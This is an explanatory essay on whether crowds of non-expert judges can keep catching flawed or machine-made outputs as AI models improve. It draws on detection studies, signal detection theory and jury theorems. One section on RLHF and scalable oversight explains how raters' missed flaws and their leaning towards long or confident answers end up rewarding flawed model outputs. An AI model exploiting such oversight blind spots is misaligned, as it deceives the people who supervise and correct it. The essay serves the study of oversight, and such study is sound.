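# Can Crowds of Non-Experts Keep Catching Flawed Machine Outputs as Quality Rises?

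## What counts as catching a flawed machine output?

Crowd judgment means asking several people to judge the same item and combining their answers into one verdict. Researchers and technology companies use it to check what machines produce because the people need no special training and cost little. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, for example, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) showed two sets of 48 video clips to paid workers on the recruitment site Prolific. Clips typically ran for seven seconds in one set and just under a minute in the other. Ten workers watched each clip and said whether someone had altered the picture or the sound. The clip then got the label most of them had chosen, a rule known as majority vote.

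These workers were non-experts, meaning they had no special training in the subject or in spotting machine-made work. They were judging where a clip came from. Much of the checking people do on machine outputs is for other problems, such as wrong answers or dangerous medical advice. A crowd could be good at one of these tasks and very bad at the other.

### Origin and error

Origin detection is deciding whether a person or a machine made something. Error detection is deciding whether an output is wrong or defective, whoever made it. The two more or less coincide for a deepfake, since the alteration is the defect, but not for most machine output. A language model (software that learns from a vast body of text to produce more of it) may write a recipe that works perfectly and that nobody can trace to a machine. An automated weather summary may be easy to recognize as machine-written and still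 get every figure right.

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked the same 697 people whether tweets were true and whether a person or a machine had written them. The tweets covered subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Twitter users had written half of them, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had written the rest. Participants averaged between 72% and 92% on truth, depending on the type of tweet, and 50% on origin, which is no better than chance. Many of the falsehoods were famous, so the truth scores probably overstate the participants' ability to spot false claims, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two tasks.

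*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with a similar result. Each of 99 Polish students read one of three dialogues about exercise and mental health written by GPT-4: one accurate, one mildly pseudoscientific and one full of invented biology. On a seven-point credibility scale, the students gave the accurate dialogue 5.3 and the others 3.7 and 3.4. Students who saw more gaps in their own health knowledge rated the pseudoscience less credible, but were no better at recognising that an AI was involved. More students attributed the accurate dialogue to AI (69.7%) than either of the others, but with 33 readers per dialogue, that difference could easily be due to chance.

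How well people detect machine origin can still suggest something about how well they catch flaws, because flaws sometimes reveal that a machine wrote the text. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 504 people to rate the origin and truth of news fragments on separate sliders. The same team had explained in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) that a single real-or-fake question wrongly treats a machine's paraphrase of a true story as misinformation. Participants recognised machine-written fragments 58.6% of the time when the content was false and 44.6% when it was true. If readers rely partly on mistakes to recognise machine-written text, a fall in origin detection is some evidence that glaring mistakes are becoming rarer.

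Failing to tell machine text from human text is poor evidence that nobody could find the remaining mistakes, because people guessing at origin often don't look for them. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), paid evaluators correctly distinguished GPT-3's writing from human writing 49.9% of the time. When the researchers sorted a sample of the evaluators' reasons, 47% of the labels concerned form, such as spelling and style, and only 25% concerned what the text said. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), Dou, Forbes and colleagues had crowd workers mark the exact words that contained a problem and choose from ten types, such as bad arithmetic or self-contradiction. This procedure again showed a measurable gap between GPT-3 and human writers. The workers had first passed a paid training course, so they were slightly better trained than the usual crowd. They also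 marked faults in the human writing, and under one choice of settings GPT-3's text received as few error marks as the human text.

A reader's overall impression of quality is also an unreliable guide to whether a person or a machine made something. In the studies that *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews, people often mistook AI documents for human work and rated them higher. But in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), people responded more favorably to human-made posts than to AI posts, even when the human posts were fake.

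People seem to do worse at both tasks when they rush. In Loth and colleagues' data, answers that took longer than the median of 34 seconds were better on origin (56.4% against 47.8%) and on truth (74.1% against 67.3%). The comparison is exploratory, since the slow answers may have come from more careful people. But lessons about attention may well carry over from one task to the other, even where accuracy figures do not.

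### Misses, false alarms and the mix of items

A judge who sorts items into two categories can make two types of error. A miss is passing a fake or flawed item as genuine or sound, and a false alarm is flagging a genuine or sound item. A single accuracy figure combines both errors, and it also depends on the base rate, the share of items that are fake or flawed.

Suppose that a batch of 100 videos contains 10 fakes and 90 real ones, and that three judges go through it.

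| Judge | Fakes caught (of 10) | Misses | Real videos passed (of 90) | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "real" | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Even-handed | 8 | 2 | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Reluctant to say "fake" | 3 | 7 | 89 | 1 | 92% |

In a batch of 90 real videos and 10 fakes, a judge who always says "real" scores 90% without watching any of them. An even-handed judge, who correctly identifies 80% of the fakes and 80% of the real videos, scores only 80%. With 50 fakes and 50 real videos, the always-"real" judge would drop to 50%, while the even-handed judge would still score 80%. The share of fakes also affects how often a flag is correct. Only 8 of the even-handed judge's 26 flags are correct in the first batch, compared with 40 of 50 in the evenly split batch.

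Published accuracy figures also need to be compared with the score someone would get by always giving the same answer. Three quarters of the clips that Soprano and colleagues used were altered, so a worker who always answered "altered" would have scored 75%, compared with 43.8% for majority vote on the set of shorter clips. Loth and colleagues compared their participants' 58.4% accuracy in judging origin with a chance baseline of 50%. But by their own counts, at least 2,355 of the 2,438 judgments concerned machine-written fragments, so someone who moved every slider to "machine" would have scored at least 96%. The 58.4% therefore mostly reflects how willing participants were to answer "machine".

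Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates two things that accuracy mixes up. Sensitivity is how well a judge tells the two kinds of item apart. Response bias is how far the judge leans towards one answer whatever the item. Both come from two rates: *H*, the share of fakes that the judge flags, and *F*, the share of real items that the judge flags. If *z* converts a rate into its position on a standard bell curve, then

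sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A *d′* of zero means the judge flags fakes no more often than real items, and a positive *c* means a lean towards "real". (Rates of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite *z*, so researchers adjust them slightly inwards.) The even-handed judge in the table has a *d′* of about 1.7 and a *c* of zero. The reluctant judge has nearly the same *d′* and a *c* of about 1.4. When one video in ten is fake, that is roughly the lean that gives the most correct answers for that level of skill, under the standard model's assumption that the two kinds of item have bell curves of equal width. A judge paid for accuracy therefore has a reason to let seven fakes in ten through.

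Real judges vary in both sensitivity and lean. Participants in Spitale and colleagues' study labelled 37% of GPT-3's tweets and 37% of human tweets as machine-written, which means they had zero sensitivity and a clear lean towards "human". In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), people sorted 18 videos into AI-generated and human-made with an average accuracy of 62%, a *d′* of 0.66 and a *c* of 0.02, which indicates some skill and almost no lean as a group. One AI judge in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick, had an extreme lean towards "real". It accepted 98.5% of the real photographs as real and caught 9.1% of the images from ChatGPT-4o.

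People may lean the other way when they judge whether something is true. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants. They told true headlines from false ones well, but doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news. Most of those experiments used falsehoods that fact-checkers had already exposed. In three papers whose researchers took headlines as outlets published them, people were less discerning and leaned towards belief, so the choice of headlines can reverse the lean.

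Confusing bias with sensitivity can also make training look more effective than it is. Bad News is an online game that aims to teach players to recognise fake news. According to *Re-examining the bad news game*, an earlier reanalysis found that in all but two experiments the game made players more suspicious of headlines in general without making them better at telling true from false. If players were tested only on false headlines, this added suspicion would look like improvement.

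### What it means for quality to rise

Machine output can get better by containing fewer flaws. If a model's error rate drops from one answer in five to one in fifty, each remaining error could be as easy to see as before, but rarity changes how people judge. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from visual search experiments, including tasks modelled on baggage screening and the reading of medical scans. As targets became rare, observers leaned much more towards answering "absent", by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell whether a target was there barely changed. Smaller studies found bigger shifts, so the true effect is probably somewhat weaker. In an experiment that Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, students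 who knew that only one blood cell in ten was cancerous missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

Nobody in those experiments was checking machine output, so the size of the effect on that task is a guess. The direction still matters. Suppose checkers catch 80% of errors when 200 answers in 1,000 are wrong, and 50% when only 20 are. They miss fewer errors, 10 instead of 40, but anyone who relies on them to find one rare and dangerous error is worse off.

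Better output may instead mean subtler flaws, which lower a judge's sensitivity because flawed and sound items look more alike. Dou and colleagues saw part of this in GPT-2 and GPT-3, models from 2019 and 2020. Incoherent passages, factual slips and violations of common sense became less frequent in the larger models, while arithmetic errors, grammar errors and drifting from the prompt levelled off. Self-contradiction was less common in the smallest model than in some larger ones, apparently because its text was too incoherent to contradict itself. Current models write far more cleanly than either, so the specific error types are out of date, but the study still usefully shows that obvious faults can become rarer while faults that take more effort to notice persist.

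Finally, the presentation may become more convincing while the flaws stay the same. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely a language model's answer was to be right, given the model's explanation of it. They varied the explanations' length and how confident the wording was. Longer explanations raised people's confidence, pushing them towards a verdict of "sound", even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. But when the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

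A new model may well make fewer mistakes, make them harder to spot, and write smoother prose, all at once. We cannot tell from a drop in a crowd's accuracy alone which of these changes caused it. If the mix of items has also shifted, accuracy can even rise while the crowd catches a smaller share of the flaws.

### Where non-expert judges enter AI training and oversight

AI companies use human judgments to train their systems as well as to check them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, often by choosing the better of two answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. The raters may be paid workers or ordinary users, and many have no expertise in what they rate. When they miss a flaw in an answer, the training rewards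 the model for producing similar answers. Raters who must choose between two answers can't approve both, but they can still lean towards whichever is longer or sounds more confident.

Scalable oversight methods aim to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably check unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers often test these methods on non-experts judging answers beyond their own knowledge, because this is the nearest available stand-in for experts judging a system more capable than they are. In both RLHF and scalable oversight, the judges already know that a machine wrote the answer, and their job is to find errors in it.

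## When do more votes help, and when do they make matters worse?

The case for asking many people instead of one goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who published a theorem about juries in 1785. Imagine an odd number of judges, *n*, who each choose between two answers, one of them correct. Every judge has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly. The judges are also independent, meaning that learning whether one of them is right gives no clue about the others. The majority verdict is correct if more than half of the judges are, so its probability of being correct is the sum of the probabilities of all such outcomes:

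*P*(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 up to *n*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from *n*. The table gives the result for judges slightly better than a coin toss and for judges slightly worse.

| Number of judges | Majority correct if *p* = 0.60 | Majority correct if *p* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
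| 101 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

To see why the two columns move apart, add two judges to an existing panel. They can change the verdict only if the panel split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the losers. Sometimes they overturn a wrong verdict and sometimes a right one. For a panel of *n* = 2*m* + 1, the net gain in accuracy is

C(*n*, *m*) [*p*(1 − *p*)]ᵐ⁺¹ (2*p* − 1)

Everything in this expression is positive except possibly the last bracket, which is negative when *p* is below one half. Each added pair of judges then makes the verdict less likely to be correct, so the best panel is a single judge.

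People can do worse than a coin flip when something misleads them, such as a wrong answer that repeats a popular misconception or a right answer that sounds implausible.

### When some flaws are harder to see

Condorcet's *p* is the same for every item, but real items differ in difficulty. Suppose that 70% of judges catch each easy flaw and 30% catch each hard one. A majority vote of enough independent judges from this population will catch almost every easy flaw and almost no hard ones. As more such judges join, the accuracy of majority voting approaches the share of items that more than half of the population gets right, which is called the large-crowd limit. In this example, the limit is the share of flaws that are easy.

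| Share of flaws that are easy | Caught by one judge, on average | Caught by 11 judges | Large-crowd limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 75% | 80% |
| 30% | 42% | 33% | 30% |

Rising quality can move a crowd from the top row to the bottom one. Suppose a model's answers to 1,000 questions contain 175 flaws, 140 easy to catch and 35 hard. Its developers then fix 125 of the easy ones, leaving 15 easy flaws and 35 hard ones. A single judge would miss about 67 flaws before the improvement and 29 after it. A large crowd would miss the 35 hard flaws both times. The crowd therefore goes from missing about half as many flaws as one judge to missing more, even though the judges are as skilled as before.

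The crowd does harm here only in comparison with a single judge, since no more flaws get past it than before. It also still does well on sound answers. If each judge wrongly flags 20% of the 950 sound answers, one judge raises 190 false alarms and a large crowd raises almost none. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would keep adding voters, because the crowd is right on about 97% of all 1,000 answers and the single judge on 78%. But the crowd catches 15 of the 50 flaws, while the single judge catches 21.

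Real developers won't fix flaws in such a neat order, but the changes Dou and colleagues saw between GPT-2 and GPT-3 were a milder version of the same pattern.

This kind of failure can occur even when judges' average accuracy is above one half. Suppose 90% of judges are right on each of six items in ten, and 45% are right on each of the other four. The average judge scores 72%. Majority voting raises accuracy to about 76% with five judges, but accuracy then falls to 66% with 101 and approaches 60% as the crowd grows further. The early votes help a lot on the easy items. Once those are nearly all correct, further votes mostly make the majority more likely to be wrong on the others.

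Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, worked out when the accuracy of majority voting rises and then falls in this way. Their formula for the best number of votes also gives about five for this mixture. They saw the same pattern when they put high-school physics questions to the language model GPT-3.5 many times and took the most common answer. Accuracy rises and then falls only if there are enough easy items and the chance of a correct vote is further above one half on those items than it is below one half on the hard ones. With chances of 70% and 30%, which are equally far from one half, extra votes help at every crowd size if more than half of the flaws are easy, and hurt at every size if fewer than half are.

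Some researchers have taken this as a reason to keep groups small. *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* (Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, 2015) models committees facing problems of varying difficulty. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic is a professor, later modelling favoured groups of about five to seven when most tasks are easy and a few are hard. A small group is a noisy sample of the population, so the few people who get a hard question right sometimes form its majority by luck. That helps on average, but it is a poor way to look for one particular dangerous flaw. If 30% of judges can see the flaw, a panel of three deciding by majority vote catches it 22% of the time, compared with 30% for a single judge.

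### Correlated judgments

Varying difficulty also breaks Condorcet's assumption of independence, because it correlates judges' errors even if the judges have never met. A flaw that one judge misses is more likely to be a hard one, so other judges are more likely to miss it too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the resulting dilemma. Votes may well be independent once we hold fixed everything that affects them all, such as the evidence and how misleading it is. But in some of those fixed situations, the evidence will mislead most judges. If we instead average over all situations, judges may well be right more often than not, but their votes are no longer independent. Condorcet's two assumptions, independence and better-than-even accuracy, are therefore rarely plausible under the same description of the task. In a weaker version of the theorem, larger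 crowds still do at least as well as smaller ones if, for every margin, judges' accuracy is above one half by that margin at least as often as it is below one half by the same margin. Even then, larger crowds never become infallible, because they are limited by the evidence they have.

One common way to express the cost of correlation is the effective number of judges. Suppose that *n* people each give a numerical judgment with variance σ², and that any two judgments have correlation ρ. The variance of their average contains *n* terms for the individual judgments and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for the pairs, which add up to

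(σ²/*n*) [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

The average of *m* independent judgments has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If 100 judges' errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the effective number of independent judges is 100/10.9, or about 9. Another hundred judges would raise it to 9.6, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, or 10. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for sources whose errors follow a joint bell curve, and found them strikingly low.

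The accuracy of a majority vote depends on how often more than half of the judges are wrong together. The effective number describes how much an average would vary, so putting it into Condorcet's formula doesn't give the majority's accuracy. The three populations below have the same average accuracy and the same correlation between judges, so they have the same effective number.

| Share of judges who are right | Average accuracy | Correlation | Effective judges out of 100 | Large-crowd limit |
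|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% on a fifth of items, 54% on the rest | 62% | 0.11 | 8.5 | 100% |
| 70% on four fifths of items, 30% on the rest | 62% | 0.11 | 8.5 | 80% |
| 78% on half of the items, 46% on the other half | 62% | 0.11 | 8.5 | 50% |

The correlation here is the variance, across items, of the share of judges who are right, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy. A majority vote of nine independent judges, each 62% accurate, would be right 77% of the time, which doesn't match any of the three populations. Panels of AI judges can also be worth a similar number of independent votes but differ in accuracy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 votes on each of three datasets, while the panel's accuracy ranged from 72% to 89%.

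Correlation also makes unanimous verdicts less trustworthy. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, all 14 will be wrong together about once in 20 million items. In a simulation reported in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a built-in correlation of 0.2 raised the rate to about once in 2,000, and a correlation of 0.5 to about once in 66. An organisation that skips further checks whenever its judges all agree would be relying on the one-in-20-million rate, which assumes that the judges are independent.

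### Shared difficulty and social influence

Judges can make the same mistake because each misjudges an item independently or because they copy one another. Hiding each judge's answer from the others prevents copying, but it doesn't help them catch a flaw that is hard for everyone to spot.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, isolated the effect of copying. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. Each student sat in a cubicle, estimated each answer five times, and earned money for being close. Between rounds, the students saw either the group's average, everyone's estimates so far, or no information about the others' answers. When they had information about the others' answers, their estimates moved closer together,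 but the group's combined estimate became hardly any more accurate. The true value moved from the middle of the group's estimates towards the edge, and the students became more confident.

Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that helps explain this result. The average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of the group's average plus the spread of the estimates around that average. If the spread shrinks while the group's error stays the same, individuals must have moved closer to the truth on average. So copying was sensible for each student, but it could have misled outsiders, who would have seen 12 similar answers and taken them for strong evidence.

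Later findings are more encouraging. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that talking or sharing estimates could help or harm. Groups were more likely to improve when a few members had started with enormous overestimates, because these distort a plain average and discussion can bring them closer to the other estimates.

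Both studies concern numerical estimates, and it's unclear how far their findings apply to yes-or-no checks. Yes-or-no votes have no extreme values, so discussion shouldn't help by moderating them, and early opinions are probably more dangerous than they are with estimates. If the first few judges pass a flawed answer and later judges can see the tally, some who had noticed the flaw may decide they were wrong. Collecting votes privately before any discussion seems the safer default, and it also records who disagreed.

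Even when judges vote privately, they can share an error, meaning that many of them get the same item wrong for the same reason. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, reports an example from online marketing. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page and records which version leads to more sales or sign-ups. Fifteen practitioners, each with at least two years' experience running such tests, picked the version they thought had won from each of 50 pairs of pages. All 50 tests had a statistically significant winner, and the original page had won half of them.

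The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 pairs. Coin tosses would have been about as accurate, but the practitioners agreed with one another more than coin tosses would. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.53 with one another and −0.03 with the real outcomes. The correlation between their votes was 0.54, so the 15 of them were equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges. Their confident answers were no more accurate than the rest.

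Dooskin's explanation is that the practitioners had all learned the same trade wisdom about what ought to sell. If that wisdom is right about half the time, the large-crowd limit is about 50%, and recruiting another thousand practitioners would not help. With only fifty pairs in the test, the panel's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 61%. Dooskin's company also sells AI predictions of the same outcomes, so it benefits if human experts look weak. The agreement among the practitioners is harder to dismiss than their exact score. They were experienced and working in their own field, which suggests that experts can share errors too.

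### What better ways of counting can repair

A majority vote uses very little of what judges know. It counts each person equally, requires more than half of them to flag an item, and leaves out how they expect others to vote. Changing any of these can catch some flaws that a majority misses, if someone has the extra information the change requires.

Weighting gives more influence to better judges. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, an equal vote among the three is right 79% of the time, so the best judge would do better alone. For independent judges, the ideal weight is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the judge's chance of being right. That is about 2.2 for the strong judge and 0.4 for each weak one, so six weak judges would have to agree to overrule the strong one. Setting these weights requires a record of how each judge did on items with known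 answers.

Without such a record, how often a judge agrees with the others can serve as a rough substitute, as Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. This works only if judges are right more often than not. On flaws that fool most people, it would give the most weight to the judges who are fooled most often. Berger and colleagues also note that elaborate weights often fail to beat a simple majority, partly because people estimate them from limited and noisy data. Even perfect weights can't help with a flaw that good and bad judges miss equally often.

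Recalibration keeps the votes equal but changes how many flags it takes to reject an answer. It is the natural fix when judges lean towards calling answers sound. Suppose that 30% of judges flag each hard flaw and 10% flag each sound answer. A majority vote of 100 judges would catch almost none of the hard flaws. Rejecting any answer with more than 20 flags would catch about 98% of them and reject fewer than one sound answer in a thousand. The lower cutoff works with the same votes because hard flaws draw about 30 flags on average and sound answers about 10.

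Choosing the cutoff requires a set of flawed and sound items with known answers, and these must resemble the items the crowd will judge. This requirement is hard to meet if quality keeps rising. If flaws become so subtle that only 15% of judges notice them, a cutoff of 20 would catch fewer than one in ten, and setting a lower one would require finding enough of the new flaws by other means. If judges flag sound answers as often as flawed ones, no cutoff works. The experiments on fake media test how much weighting and recalibration help in practice.

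A third repair needs no known answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person to vote and to predict how others will vote. Their method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is the state's best-known city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg, vote no, and expect to be outvoted. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, the actual vote for "yes" falls short of it, and "no" wins.

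Prelec and colleagues explain the logic with a biased coin. Suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would say yes if it were. People know both figures but aren't sure which one applies, so their predictions of the yes vote fall somewhere between the two. The actual yes vote is then below the predictions if the true answer is no (60%) and above them if it is yes (90%).

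Asking people how confident they are doesn't achieve the same thing. In the Philadelphia case, people on both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also construct two questions for which ideally rational people would give the same votes with the same confidence, although the right answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. No method that uses only votes and confidence could get both right.

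Across 490 questions on topics from state capitals to skin lesions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21% fewer errors than majority vote. In one set of questions, art professionals and laypeople guessed whether modern artworks cost more than $30,000, and both groups leaned towards low prices because expensive works are rare. The average professional had a 30% chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect recalibrated the vote by lowering the share needed for a "high price" verdict from 50% to about 25%, with the cutoff based on people's predictions instead of a list of known prices.

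The method could suit subtle machine errors. Someone who spots a faulty step in a fluent answer may expect most readers to miss it, just as the people who knew about Harrisburg expected to be outvoted. But the method depends on judges having some idea of what others will think. In the one study that used paid online workers, who answered general knowledge questions, most of the average predictions were between 40% and 60%, and the method cut errors by only 14%.

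Asking voters to predict each other's votes also requires an informed minority. If nobody notices a flaw, there are no surprising votes to count. The A/B-test practitioners may have lacked such a minority. Those who picked the real winner seem to have had no better grounds than those who picked the loser. If so, asking them to predict each other's votes would only have measured how widely they shared the same beliefs.

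## Can individual people still tell machine-made work from human work?

The large-crowd limit depends on how well individuals judge each item. Most of the evidence on individuals concerns origin detection, partly because experimenters know who or what made each item, whereas finding out whether an answer is wrong may take an expert. In a test with equal numbers of machine-made and human-made items, guessing scores 50%. People's average scores mostly fall between 40% and 70%.

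### Text

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could tell web text from the output of GPT-2, then among the best language models available. Half of the passages came from each source. Judges guessed after seeing the first few words, then again each time the visible text doubled, up to about 150 words. Untrained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online jobs, scored around 50% even on the full passages, which is no better than chance. University students who had first gone through ten examples as a group averaged 71.4%, and the best of them reached 85% or more. Later papers tend to quote the students' average.

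*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* comes closer to isolating the effect of a better model. The researchers collected 50 stories, 50 local news articles and 50 recipes by people, then had GPT-2 and GPT-3 each write the same number from the same example prompts. Each of 780 Mechanical Turk workers read five texts, some by people and some by one of the two models. Workers identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time with GPT-2, but did no better than chance with GPT-3. The human texts, the instructions and the pay did not change, so the better model is the likely cause of the drop.

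Averaged over the three kinds of text, workers caught about 48% of GPT-2's texts and 36% of GPT-3's. They were equally confident with both models, answering "definitely" about half the time. Their score of 57.9% with GPT-2 was higher than that of Ippolito and colleagues' workers, who judged text from a smaller version of the same model. Differences of this size between studies can evidently come from the choice of texts and people, so experiments that change only the generator are much more useful.

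The same researchers tried three quick kinds of training on 1,170 new workers, using GPT-3 for all the machine-written texts. Written advice to watch for repetition and factual mistakes, and to pay less attention to spelling and style, brought accuracy to 52%. Three practice texts with answers and explanations brought it to 55%, and practice on pairs of texts brought it to 53%. Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference, and only when the researchers pooled the results for all three kinds of text. Workers who had practised caught about half of GPT-3's texts instead of 36%, but raised a few more false alarms. They also said "definitely" 65% of the time, so their confidence rose more than their accuracy.

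In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) also changed one feature of the generator at a time. University students taking a course on AI read passages sentence by sentence and tried to say where a machine had taken over from the human writer. They picked the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With short stories, they did worse when the largest version of GPT-2 had written the continuation than when the smallest had. Training the model further on recipes made no clear difference to how well they spotted machine-written recipes.

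These comparisons support the claim that accuracy falls as models write better, at least for the models of 2019 and 2020. Once accuracy is at chance, a better model can hardly lower it further. That may be why *Can Humans Tell?*, by Loth and colleagues, found no significant difference among six newer models, which ranged from small ones that anyone can download to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. People used a slider to rate whether a human or a machine had written each news fragment, and the average rating for every model was near the middle. Ratings for fragments by human journalists and writers were not significantly different.

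That second result is weak evidence that people have no ability to tell the difference. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so only about 50 of the 2,318 ratings were of human writing. With so few, the researchers could easily have missed a gap of a third of a standard deviation between ratings of human and machine writing, about what judges with 57% accuracy would produce in a balanced test. Some of the published counts are also inconsistent. The 2,318 ratings came from 1,054 people, or about two each, but Loth and colleagues give a median of 12. This makes their finding that accuracy declines after about 30 fragments hard to interpret.

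In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 251 judges to read pairs of opinion pieces on remote work and choose the one "written by a human". All 21 writers had access to the same AI chatbot, and on average their submissions copied its text almost word for word. Tabach had told one writer in each pair, but not the other, that an AI detection tool would scan the result. Judges chose the warned writer's piece in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons.

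Since neither piece was purely human work, the 54.13% figure does not measure detection accuracy. It might mean that warned writers made their pieces sound more human, although Tabach found no difference in vocabulary, sentence structure or the amount copied. His significance test also treats all 1,999 choices as independent, but the judges chose repeatedly among the same 41 pieces, so two or three unusually natural pieces by warned writers could have produced the whole effect.

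### Faces, photographs, voices and video

Image studies are harder to compare over time because researchers have usually changed the people, the pictures and the task along with the generator. In a well-known 2022 experiment, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid mixed photographs of real faces with faces from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains one program to generate images that a second program, trained to detect fakes, classifies as real. Participants correctly classified about 48% of the faces. People also rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy than the real ones, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*.

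The average combines groups of faces with very different results. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the data in *AI Hyperrealism* and found that people had judged 69.5% of the White AI faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the real White faces. For other faces, the two figures were nearly equal, at about 51%. StyleGAN2 had learned mainly from photographs of White people, which probably made its White faces more convincing. Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 new participants, who judged 65.9% of the AI faces and 51.1% of the real ones to be human. This confirms that other people mistake the same pictures for real ones, but it is weaker evidence about AI faces in general, especially since the researchers had screened out pictures with obvious glitches.

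Most newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it into a picture. People often do better on their images. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed a week of play in August 2024 from an online game run by Microsoft. Roughly 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments, 62% of them correct. Two thirds of the pictures were AI-made, so a player who always answered "AI" would have scored about 68%. The players still showed some skill, because they caught 63% of the AI images and wrongly flagged only about 41% of the real ones, for a *d′* a little under 0.6.

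Players did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes. They were wrong more often than right on two kinds of fake: GAN faces, made with the oldest technique in the game, and real photographs in which a program had replaced a single object. Roca and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the generators, because they had not chosen equally realistic pictures from each. Even so, a newer generator does not automatically make pictures harder to catch. An earlier test, *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), had also found accuracy of about 61%, so there is no sign that accuracy fell between the two studies.

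*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, June 2026) tested the same 172 people on both faces and voices. The synthetic faces came from Firefly, Adobe's diffusion model, and the real ones from the same photo collection that Nightingale and Farid had used. Participants saw each face for 2.75 seconds and were right 65.5% of the time, compared with the 48% for StyleGAN2 faces. They had seen labelled examples first, which may account for some of the difference. With voices cloned by an ElevenLabs tool, they were right only 54.0% of the time. A person's accuracy with faces was a very poor predictor of their accuracy with voices.

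Faces generated by ChatGPT were much harder to detect. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants correctly identified 62% of the real photographs but only 20% of the synthetic images.

| What people judged | Machine-made items caught | Human-made items recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| White faces, StyleGAN2 | 34% | 51% | 43% |
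| Mixed images, 2023 test | 56% | 67% | 61% |
| Mixed images, Microsoft game, 2024 | 63% | 59% | 61% |
| Faces, Adobe Firefly | 57% | 74% | 65% |
| Cloned voices, ElevenLabs | 51% | 56% | 54% |
| Faces, ChatGPT | 20% | 62% | 41% |

Results vary even more for video. *Is this real?* lists earlier experiments in which average accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%. Accuracy depends on which fakes the researcher picks, and people do much worse on the best fakes than on clumsy ones.

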